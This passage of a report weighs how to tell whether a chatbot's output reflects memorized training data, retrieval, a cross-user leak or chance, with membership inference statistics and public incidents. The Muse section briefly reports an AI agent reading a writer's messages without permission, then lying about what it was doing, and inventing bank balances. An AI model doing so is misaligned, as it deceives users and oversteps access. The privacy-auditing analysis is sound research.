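| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

So the models rarely produced a long copy when given an ordinary sentence, but often did when given an empty prompt. OLMo 3 had the highest rate, and most of its long matches were code and programming exercises. For the other models, the matches without a prompt included licences, web page templates and notices from old newspapers. Most of this text occurs many times in the training data and reveals little about anyone, but some of it occurs only once. Barmina and colleagues measured matches with text that occurs only once for one of the models, Comma. They found a long match in 6.6% of its outputs without a prompt, compared with 5.1% of those that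 began from a training document.

They summarize the comparison in a single score. If f is how much a model reproduces, measured with a given kind of prompt, the score is

f(ordinary prompt) / [f(ordinary prompt) + f(training opening)]

A score of 0.5 means the model reproduces the same amount in both cases. On a measure of near-exact copying, everyday and subject-related sentences scored between 0.02 and 0.20, while OLMo 3 without a prompt scored 0.74. The score is relative, so a low-scoring model can still reproduce more text than a high-scoring one.

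A standard test checks whether a model given the opening of a training document continues with that document's actual text. In the study, the models reproduced the next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases, and most of the long matches came from other documents. An auditor who checks only for the expected continuation would miss a private passage from a different document.

These figures are for base models given a sentence to continue, not for chatbots answering questions. Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could raise or lower the rates.

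Google has tested its own models for memorized training data, and its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) says that the outputs classed as memorized contained no personal information. This evidence is useful because Google can search data that outsiders can't see, but it covers only text that Google's test counted as memorized. According to Barbero and colleagues, the test required a continuation to be at least 90% similar to the original. Their example of a copied arithmetic problem with altered options was only about 70% similar, so it would not have counted. The Gemini result is therefore weak evidence about whether a memorized surname might appear in an otherwise new story.

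### The German song lyrics

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I had to decide whether an output showed that a model had stored a text. GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of German songwriters and publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?"

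The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), establishes that the lyrics were in the training data and that ChatGPT did not search the web for its answers, which left the model's weights as the obvious source. OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the outputs by repeating their prompts and by telling custom versions of ChatGPT that they were experts on lyrics. It also noted that nearly all of the outputs differed from the original lyrics, and called them hallucinations.

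The court ruled mostly for GEMA. According to a headnote to the judgment, comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt can be enough to establish memorization. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm summary, and PwC's *LG München* both report that the court ruled out coincidence because of the songs' complexity and length.

This reasoning is sound for a long stretch of lyrics. The prompts contained little more than the song's title, so the model could not have copied the words from them. A long match by chance is implausible even after a few dozen repeated requests, and even with some wrong words, if many full lines are right. The argument is weaker for short fragments, and OpenAI described the outputs for "36 Grad" and "Männer" as fragmentary. For those, it would help to ask the model for lyrics of similar songs released after its training and count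 how many lines it gets right by chance.

The case is under appeal. Lemley and Cooper agree that extraction is evidence of memorization, as long as the method can exclude chance matches. In their own experiments, they regard a passage that comes out once in 1,000 attempts as strong evidence. But they argue that memorization alone does not settle whether a model contains a "copy" under US copyright law. They think the most likely outcome under current law is that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy.

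On this view, the 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama has memorized would not all count as a copy, because the model won't output most of it in practice. US courts have not yet ruled on the question. An English court reached the opposite conclusion from the Munich court, but its case involved an image model and different evidence.

### Searching the training data

For a few open models, anyone with enough computing power can search the training data for a suspicious phrase. Barmina and colleagues built a tool that finds every stretch of an output that occurs word for word in the training data and retrieves documents that contain it. Indexing the roughly 6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3 took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage. With this index, the tool can establish whether the colleague's phone number was in the indexed data and on which pages.

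A match in such a large collection can easily be accidental. When Barmina and colleagues sampled 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, 826 of them occurred in full in OLMo 3's training data. After they removed all such sentences from their prompts, the remaining ones still shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training data on average, and the longest stretch was 49 tokens. Finding "Marcus Chen" in the data would therefore be almost no evidence of recall, since such a common name is bound to appear there.

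Searching the training data for exact words misses paraphrases and altered copies. It may also miss the source if the index covers only pre-training data, because a chatbot has also learned from post-training data. Even an exact match shows only that the model could have memorized the text. To show that training on the matching page led to the output, researchers would have to retrain the model without that page or compare the probability the model assigns to the text with the probability it assigns to similar unseen text.

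Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A web search shows only that a page is public now. The company may have filtered it out before training, or trained on a version that has since disappeared. Few services return token probabilities, and output filters may block memorized text before the user sees it. Researchers use statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data to work around some of these limits, with mixed success.

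An outsider can still compare older and newer text by counting how often the model completes each correctly. Suppose an auditor collects 50 staff pages that were online well before a model's training data ended and 50 similar pages that appeared afterwards. With web search and memory turned off, the auditor gives the model the text before each phone number and has it complete the number 20 times. If the model gets at least one completion right for 6 of the older pages and none of the newer ones, a one-sided Fisher's exact test puts the probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance at about 1.3%. That would be fairly good evidence that the model has memorized some of the older numbers. If the colleague's number is among the six, and nothing on his page hints at its digits, the model probably memorized it, though perhaps from another page.

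## Can membership inference prove that someone's data was used?

A model can learn from a page without being able to recite it, so asking it to complete passages will miss much of its training data. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data or in a store the model retrieves from. It doesn't require the model to output the text. It seems like the right tool for someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their blog, old chats or a staff page with their phone number.

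### Measuring a model's surprise

Training on a text makes that text more probable to the model. The simplest test therefore measures the loss, which is the model's average surprise per token:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text x. The tester picks a threshold and classifies every text with a lower loss as a member of the training data. But loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A model will have a low loss on a standard cookie notice even if it never trained on that copy, and it may have a high loss on a table of chemical measurements that was in its training data.

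*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) describes several ways to correct for how hard a text is to predict. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, because repetitive text compresses well. Another uses only the least probable tokens. A third subtracts a second "reference" model's loss on the same text. If the reference model resembles the first model but did not train on the text, the difference should mostly reflect training on that text.

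The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, does this more thoroughly by training many reference models, some with the text and some without. As *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) explains, it fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and compares how well the two curves account for the loss of the model under test:

Λ(x) = p(loss | trained with x) / p(loss | trained without x)

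Membership inference can use a likelihood ratio like the one for a leak, but to test the claim that the model trained on x. Estimating this ratio reliably typically requires training dozens of reference models, which is prohibitively expensive for a large chatbot.

### What a positive result is worth

A test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

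Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data, so the prior probability of membership is 1%. The test has a true positive rate of 5%:

| | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Non-members flagged | about 10 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged document is a member | 34% | 5% |

The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 50 in the first case and 5 in the second. Even a test that wrongly flags only one non-member in 1,000 is therefore wrong about two in three of the documents it flags here. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) similarly found that, with realistic priors and thresholds, the share of LiRA's positives that were correct fell from near-perfect to substantially lower levels for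 models that generalize well. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk.

The prior matters as much here as it does for leaks. It may be well above 1% for a page on a popular public site and far below 1% for a private email.

### Early results near chance

Duan and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The non-members were held-out documents from the same collection as the training data. Outside computer code, no method reached an AUC of 0.6 in any domain, even for the model with 12 billion parameters. One reason is that these models see most texts only about once, in a very large training set. Another is that held-out text usually overlaps in part with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia passages also appeared in the training data.

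Other papers had reported much better results. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that these results could come from differences between the member and non-member texts. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published method caught 43.2% of the members. A simple classifier based on the words in each page caught 94.7% without using a language model, and checking only the dates in each page caught 52.3%.

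Such "blind" classifiers beat the best published results on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined, although sometimes only narrowly. Even texts written a month apart can differ in wording. Research papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline. Comparing older and newer staff pages raises the same problem. Comparing only the phone numbers is safer, because the last digits of a number don't depend on current events.

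Membership inference still performs poorly on more carefully built test sets. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested partly trained Pythia models on texts already used in their training and texts due to be used later. No method's AUC was significantly above 0.5, the level expected by chance, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reported better results on the OLMo 2 models, with members and non-members matched on wording and, where possible, on quality and date. The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68, raised by sets of maths exercises that were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, far more than the best method's margin of 0.18 over chance.

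### The missing comparison

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better methods can't solve the problem. To convince a judge, the owner of a text x has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used x. The relevant error rate is

false positive rate = Pr[the test flags x | the model trained without x]

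where the probability covers all the ways such a training run could have turned out. An outsider has only the one finished model. They don't know what else it trained on and can't afford to train another.

Running a membership inference test on other unseen texts does not measure its false positive rate for the text in question. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain page would still predict it well, but none would predict any other unseen page well. Testing the other pages would show no false positives, although the false positive rate for this page is 50%.

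An author could compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts, but publication also changes what the rest of the web contains. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because so many other pages mention him. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a book, which some authors cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, is weak evidence that it was trained on the book itself.

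This is a strong objection to treating a membership score as proof. The score still has some value, because a developer who can retrain a model can estimate the score's error rate, and others can plan ahead to make the comparison fairer.

### Random markers

The first reply is to plant a canary before publication, as Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend. A news site could draw a nine-digit number at random, hide it in the code of an article, and later rank it against all the other possible numbers, as in the exposure test. With a billion possible numbers, a model that never trained on the planted one would rank it in the top 1,000 at most one time in a million. This holds for any model and any training data, because the site drew the number at random. The site doesn't need the developer's help if the service returns token probabilities.

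The number must not affect any other page, so it should look meaningless. A mirror site could still copy the article along with its code, so a positive result shows that the model trained on the number, but not where the developer got it. Canaries also can't help with pages that a finished model has already trained on.

A watermark spreads the signal through a whole collection. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) make small edits to the text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often. They can detect training on the collection from the model's output alone, with a p-value below 0.01, even when the watermarked text is less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. That is still a much larger share than one person's pages would make up in a pre-training collection.

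Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction of a long, distinctive passage as proof, which is the kind of evidence GEMA used in Munich.

### Building the comparison at scale

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of the kind an outsider lacks, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for each LiRA test. When models were trained once on each text, with the recommended amount of text for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition made detection easier. Training one model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

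In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members. About half of the texts in the pool were members, so a place in the top 1,000 had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. That would raise a 1% prior probability of membership to about 2.4%. Weak evidence is therefore an obstacle, in addition to the cost of reference models.

### Testing a whole collection

Evidence of membership that is faint in one document becomes clearer when many are tested together. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposed combining several membership scores for each text and testing whether a suspect collection scores higher than a comparable one the model was not trained on. In the proposed scenario, a trusted third party runs the test to settle a dispute between a writer and a developer. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise concluded that membership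 inference works on language models only when testers have multiple documents.

Averaging removes random noise but not a systematic difference between the author's texts and the comparison set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences between blog posts caused many false positives. It warns that an author could deliberately supply an unsuitable comparison set to support a false accusation against the developer.

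Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three collection tests on 25 models, mostly to see whether the models had trained on benchmark questions. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The original method did best where it had a truly comparable unseen set, with 28 of 32 results correct, but it still missed one collection of web pages that all four models in that comparison had trained on. They counted any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so even under ideal conditions the test could wrongly flag up to one innocent developer in ten, which may be acceptable for screening but hardly for an accusation.

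### The state of the art in late 2026

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest measurement so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data used to train OLMo 2, its order and the training settings, so the researchers could rerun a late stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version with 0.135% of the text replaced by their own documents. They had sorted these into 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose which of each pair to include. The institute's original model served as a near-perfect reference because it was trained on the same data except for the replaced text.

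A single exposure had a measurable effect. Among documents new to the model, the included document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the size of the gain varied so much that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified only 3.8% of the included documents. Adjusting for noise within each document raised this to 8.8%. If one document in 500 had been included, fewer than 1% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted test would be included ones.

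For a collection, the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level is about

n ≈ [(1.645 + 0.842)/d]²

where d is the average difference within pairs, divided by its standard deviation. With the near-perfect reference, d was 0.71, so 13 pairs are enough. The results depend on how close the reference model is:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
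|---|---|---|
| The model as it was before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same recipe and data, in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original model, with the same order | 0.767 | 13 |

Without a reference, the AUC was at most 0.57. An outsider testing a closed chatbot has none of the models in the table.

Repetition made detection easier here too. The test detected 6% of research papers included once, 14% of those included twice, 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times, though the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each. A phone number printed on every page of a company's site is therefore easier to detect than one in a single post. Short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site were also much easier to detect, with 52% identified after one exposure when the researchers set a separate threshold for such posts. After post-training,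 89% of the average effect remained in the finished chat model.

Adding so many research papers also made the model more familiar with papers it hadn't been trained on. This increase was almost twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 research papers that the model hadn't been trained on with question-and-answer posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on other staff pages from the colleague's company might be familiar with his page without having been trained on it.

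The coin flips made the comparison fair, but few owners of real data have done anything similar before publishing. The study also covers only one small model and texts it saw late in training, so 13 pairs is not a general rule. Still, the study suggests that a publisher with many articles and good comparison texts has a much better case than a person with one page.

### Is the document in a live store?

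Membership inference can also test whether a document is in a retrieval store, such as a company's document database or a chatbot's saved memories. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) distinguishes this from membership in the training data. Membership in a retrieval store is usually easier to test, because a stored document can enter the context in full, whereas training leaves only a faint trace in the weights. The tester asks questions that the document would answer and checks the replies against it.

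Reported accuracy is high. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, reached an AUC of up to 0.991 with five questions per document. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, tested chat agents built with the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT. Using only the agents' replies, they got AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00 and identified 45% to 91% of stored memories at a false positive rate of 1%. If a memory had a 1% prior probability of being in the store, a positive result would raise that to only 31% to 48%. The agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the accuracy may differ for commercial chatbots.

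The main confounder is that a model may be able to answer questions about a document without having access to it. *Riddle Me This!* (Naseh, Peng et al., 2025) found many such cases. A correct answer about a famous paper is therefore poor evidence that the paper is in the database. A tester can check for this by asking the same questions with the database disconnected, if the product allows it, and by asking about similar documents known to be absent from the database.

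Related documents can also confound the test. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the stored notes recorded that a user could check a credit card balance in an app and that the app sent out special offers. When asked what the user did with the app, the agent replied that she used it to keep up with the offers, which was not in the notes. When the researchers also asked what information supported such a claim, the agent's answer showed that it was guessing. Without such follow-up questions, the test detected none of the stored memories at a false positive rate of 1%.

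### Membership is not cause

Even if the model's developer admits that the colleague's staff page was in the training data, a story about a software developer called Marcus Chen could still be a case of convergent generation. Hayes and colleagues show that a model can be very unlikely to output text it was trained on. They could not extract any of the 713 members in their top 1,000 with a meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

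A membership test may also flag the wrong text. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag unseen records that closely resemble a true member. It describes an auditor who presents a positive result in court, where the accused company shows that the same test also flags such unseen records. A name alone is even harder to test because it is so short. With their near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.59 from the first 16 tokens of a research paper, compared with 0.73 from the first 4,096.

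A negative result also does not clear the service. If the user pasted the emails into the chatbot after the model had finished training, a test of the training data should find nothing, but the service could still have retrieved the name from them.

To establish that a text caused a name to appear, an auditor needs to know how often the name would appear without it. If the text is a stored email, the auditor can remove it and measure again. If it is a training page, the auditor needs a second model trained without the page, as in the definition of counterfactual memorization. If the model trained with the page put Marcus Chen in 60% of its stories and the model trained without it did so in 59%, the page would account for about one appearance in 60, even if nobody disputed that the developer had used it.

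## What do disputed public cases show?

Outsiders following a public dispute about a striking detail in a model's output usually have a screenshot and a company statement. They rarely have the text the model received, and often nobody has published control runs.

### Meta's Muse agent

Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, reads and acts in a user's apps. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 18 November 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts, reviewed by Reuters, in which Meta employees complained of unwanted actions by Muse. Some employees had received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs.

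The most specific message came in a chat about fishing weather and tides, when Muse added that the employee's Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He wrote that he had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to someone else. In *An extreme privacy violation*, Constantin (2026) mentions that Muse offered to message the seller of a coffee table for another employee, who said it was "not my conversation".

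Meta says Muse made up many of these messages. In early November, a member of its Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to hallucinate in response. He said the made-up messages tended to be about uncomfortable topics such as finances and security. A Meta spokesman later told Reuters that many of the suspected account mix-ups were hallucinations and that the company had already addressed them.

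Neither statement covers every message. The engineer gave a likely diagnosis, and the spokesman said "many", so some messages may have had other causes. Some employees suspected that Muse was mixing up accounts, but neither man confirmed it. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other users.

Later coverage was less careful. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations" but doesn't say who confirmed it. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* connects the exposure of bank balances to shared chat links, a connection Reuters did not make. The station may have combined two stories. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reported that in October researchers had accessed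 6,800 shared Muse conversations, some with internal company documents. Those conversations were real, but outsiders reached them through the sharing feature, so the incident is not evidence that Muse put one user's data into another user's chat.

The engineer's account is plausible. A model that has to start a conversation with nothing to report may well invent news, and an invented bank balance will naturally include cents. A cross-user leak would also fit what happened. A fault in shared software could mix up accounts, as ChatGPT's shared connections did in March 2023, even if each agent runs in its own virtual machine (a separate simulated computer), as Meta says.

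Meta could test the two explanations by searching its records for the balances. Suppose 100,000 Muse users had connected accounts at both banks, and each balance was equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000. There are a million possible amounts for each account, so the expected number of users who had both balances by chance is

100,000 / (1,000,000 × 1,000,000) = 10⁻⁷

Real balances are not spread so evenly, but finding a user with both balances would still be very strong evidence of a leak. A match on only one would be much weaker evidence, since under the same assumptions there is about a 10% chance that somebody has a given Capital One balance. If no user had either balance, it would become more likely that Muse invented them, provided Meta's records were complete. They might not be, because Muse might have read a balance from a screen without storing it anywhere that Meta could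 search.

Meta could also run the built-in prompts on test accounts that contain no financial data. If bank updates appeared there about as often as in employees' chats, a leak wouldn't be needed to explain the ones employees saw. The test would have to use the version of Muse that sent those messages, since Meta says employees have different versions from the public. Meta couldn't estimate how often employees saw bank updates from their posts, because people post about messages that startle them and not about the rest.

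Another complaint is better supported. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she said she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague had found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, but Meta's spokesperson said users must opt in. Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, and got Muse to read Signal messages. It used the notification permission on Android, and accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

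This shows that Muse could reach Signal messages without a connection to Signal. It doesn't show exactly what happened on the employee's phone, because the testers asked Muse to read messages and she had not. If the reminder came from her notifications, her own data leaked into her own chat, and Meta's explanation for the bank balances doesn't apply.

An official inquiry may produce more evidence. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) describes a multi-state investigation that Montana's attorney general announced on 23 November. Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for documents on how it uses Muse users' data and whether it creates a profile "for every person in the user's life". If such profiles exist, they would be another way for a colleague's details to reach a user's chat. But to settle the dispute over the balances, investigators would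 need the context behind those messages, which general documents on data use may not include.

### Instinct and the stranger's document

In September 2026, a user of the AI assistant Instinct reportedly received a stranger's document, and the assistant blamed a crossed delivery. That explanation is not a finding by the company. Models are unreliable at explaining their own output, and an assistant may not be able to see the system that delivers files. In another recent case, TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Muse browsed a writer's texts and then lied about what it was doing.

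The report would fit a misdelivered file, a file that the software had wrongly placed in the assistant's context, or a document that the model had invented, with a plausible name and address. A public document that the assistant found through a search could also look like a stranger's private file.

A whole document is easier to check than a name because it contains many details that someone can confirm or deny. If the company can reach the apparent owner, it should ask them to describe the document before showing it to them. If the owner can supply the date, amounts and wording, that would rule out invention. The file's upload record would then show which account it came from, and the delivery log where it went. If two deliveries had crossed, the owner might also have received something meant for the user.

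If the upload record and the delivery log both list the user's own account, the system did not deliver the file from another account. The user may have received the file from someone else and forgotten, or the assistant may have opened it through a connected folder.

### Two wrong phone numbers

In June 2025, The Guardian reported that a man waiting for a train in northern England had asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for the customer service number of TransPennine Express, a rail company. The assistant gave him the mobile number of a property executive in Oxfordshire unconnected to the railway. When he questioned this, it gave conflicting explanations, including that the number was fictional and that it might have come from a database.

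Meta said it does not train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations. It also pointed out that the executive's number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the rail company's.

The fact that the number was real is weak evidence that the model copied it. UK mobile numbers have 11 digits, so a million numbers share any given first five. If 600,000 of those were in use (a made-up figure), a model that started with those five digits and invented the rest would produce a real person's number 60% of the time. The owner's use of WhatsApp is also weak evidence, because most people in Britain with a mobile phone use it. And the story probably wouldn't have reached a newspaper if the number had been out of service.

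The number's appearance on a public website is better evidence. Suppose 10,000 of the million numbers are on public web pages. Invented digits would then match a listed number 1% of the time, whereas a number copied from a web page would always match one. A match would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of copying over chance. But if models invent the end of a number 100 times as often as they copy an unrelated person's number, the two explanations would still be equally likely.

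The shared first digits fit both explanations. A model might have learned only how the rail company's number begins and generated the rest, or it might have started correctly and then continued with a similar number it had memorized. Luo and colleagues' work on phone numbers gives some evidence that near-identical numbers influence a model's output, although in their tests the similar number was in the prompt.

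In a similar case in November 2026, Gemini and ChatGPT both gave out a Spanish engineer's mobile number. Chance is a much less plausible explanation when two companies' products give the same number. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and start with 6 or 7. If two models each invented the other eight digits at random, all eight would match about once in 100 million attempts. A cross-user leak is also unlikely, because it would require a separate fault at each company.

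The two chatbots may have used the same public source. A directory might list the engineer's number under the wrong organization, and both products could repeat the error through web search or memorization. Chance agreement would be less surprising if the number had an obvious pattern, such as 612 345 678. Models could produce a number like that because people often use such sequences as examples, and its owner would get calls from users of several chatbots.

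The following findings would help to separate the explanations in either case:

| Finding | Memorization | Web retrieval | Chance digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is on an older public page | Expected | Possible | Uncommon |
| The search record contains the number | Not needed | Expected | Very unlikely |
| The number recurs with search turned off | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely without a pattern |
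| Another company's chatbot gives it | Possible | Possible | Very unlikely without a pattern |

For the WhatsApp case, the most useful missing evidence is a record of whether the assistant searched the web before it answered. If it did not, Meta could ask the same model version for the rail company's number several hundred times with search off. Answers that all began with the same five digits but ended differently would point to guessing, while memorization would be more likely if the executive's full number kept appearing.

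In the Spanish case, the search records matter even more because two search tools could easily find the same page. An investigator should also save copies of any page that lists the number. Once news sites cover the story, a new search may find pages that did not exist when the chatbots first gave out the number.

### A false murder story with true family details

In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but Holmen does have three sons, and ChatGPT correctly named his home town, Trondheim. He also told the BBC that the age gap between the boys in the story was roughly right.

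The privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the EU rule that personal data must be accurate. This argument doesn't depend on where the true details came from, since the claim of a murder conviction was false either way.

Where the details came from is a separate question. The next table gives rough estimates of how common each detail is. The last column is made up because nobody has published the control runs needed to measure it.

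| Matching detail | Approximate share in Norway | Illustrative share of invented stories |
|---|---|---|
| Home in Trondheim | 4% of residents | 15% |
| Three children | 20% of fathers | 20% |
| All sons, given three children | 14% | 25% |
| Age gap about right | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 270 |

The last column is the relevant one because it represents the base rate. The name in the prompt already suggests that the man is Norwegian. A model that invents a Norwegian crime will probably place it in one of a few large cities, so Trondheim should appear in its stories more often than its share of the population would suggest.

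Even 1 in 270 may be too low an estimate of the chance of a match. If Holmen typed the question in Trondheim, the model could have got the town from his internet connection. Leaving that detail out raises the chance to 1 in 40. Holmen also picked out the matching details only after he had read the story, and a correct age or occupation might have struck him just as much.

Holmen's earlier searches are another possible source. noyb told the BBC that he had made several that day, including one for his brother's name, which produced multiple different stories, all false. It acknowledged that those searches could have influenced the answer about his children. If they were in the same chat, they were in the model's context. An earlier answer that placed the brother in Trondheim, for example, would make the town more likely to appear in the next answer, even if Holmen had never mentioned it.

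Memorization is also possible. A model could have learned a few facts about Holmen from a local web page and invented the rest, so the false conviction doesn't prove that the family details were guesses. noyb told TechCrunch that it had searched newspaper archives in case ChatGPT had confused Holmen with someone else, but found no explanation. That makes a simple mix-up less likely, but it doesn't rule out other sources for the family details, such as social media posts or a local sports club's website.

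The missing evidence is the full conversation, the exact model version and a set of controls. OpenAI could ask that version the same question 200 times about Holmen and 200 times about invented Norwegian names, using a clean account with search off. If 20 answers about Holmen mentioned three sons in Trondheim and only one answer about an invented name did, the model would almost certainly have learned something about him or about people with similar names. To rule out the effect of similar names, some of the invented names should include "Arve" and others "Holmen".

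If the rates were about the same, a coincidence or a clue in the original conversation would be the better explanation. OpenAI has since added web search to ChatGPT, so asking it about Holmen today can't replace this test. It would find articles about the complaint that give the number of his sons.

### Strangers' chats in one account

In January 2024, Ars Technica reported that a user in Brooklyn had found conversations in his ChatGPT history that he had not written. Some contained usernames and passwords that appeared to come from a pharmacy portal's support system. Others included the name of a presentation and details of an unpublished research proposal. He had used ChatGPT to think of names for colours and found the extra conversations when he returned from a short break.

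At first this looked like another cross-user leak. ChatGPT had shown users the titles of strangers' chats ten months earlier, so another leak was a realistic possibility. The passwords and the proposal also seemed too detailed and varied to be invented.

OpenAI investigated and concluded that someone had taken over the account. Its records showed a successful login from Sri Lanka, and the unfamiliar conversations were created from there in the same period. The company said the pattern matched groups that pool stolen accounts to give others free access to ChatGPT. This would explain why the conversations covered unrelated subjects.

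According to this explanation, the strangers had typed their questions into the Brooklyn user's account, and ChatGPT had correctly saved them in that account's history, so no data had moved between accounts. The user did see other people's real passwords, but the fault was in login security.

The user doubted that his account had been taken over. He had a nine-character password with special characters, which he said he used elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. That makes a takeover somewhat less likely, but it doesn't rule out malicious software on his computer or a fake login page. Two independent records support a takeover: the login and the place where the conversations were created match in country and time. A fault that only displayed other customers' chats would not normally create a new login from Sri Lanka.

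Outsiders could not examine OpenAI's records, and the company had an interest in an explanation that did not involve a fault in its own service. Still, its explanation was much more specific than a statement that a model hallucinated, because it referred to events that an independent auditor could check. Ars Technica noted that ChatGPT then gave users no way to see recent logins or turn on two-factor authentication. A list of logins could have given the user the decisive evidence.

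The screenshots alone could not have settled the case. Rerunning prompts would not have helped either, because the disputed text was in the chat history and no model had to generate it for the Brooklyn user.

### The exact manuscript title

In a forum post, a user argued that a chatbot's use of the exact title of their manuscript proved that the company had retained it. An exact title feels like a fingerprint, but its value as evidence depends on the title and on the request. A model that reads a summary of a novel about a widow in a lighthouse could easily suggest *The Keeper's Light*. It would be far less likely to suggest *Eleven Onions for Tirana*. (Both titles are invented examples.)

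The user may also have got the title from a chatbot. If a model suggested it in an earlier session, the same model could suggest it again to anyone who describes a similar plot. The match would then reflect convergent generation, even though the title is on a real manuscript.

"Retained" can also mean several things. The title may still be in the user's chat history or in a saved memory, where the product is meant to keep it. The company may have kept a file that the user believed was deleted. Or a later model may have trained on the manuscript and memorized the title. Any of these could produce the same output, but only the kept file would mean that deletion had failed.

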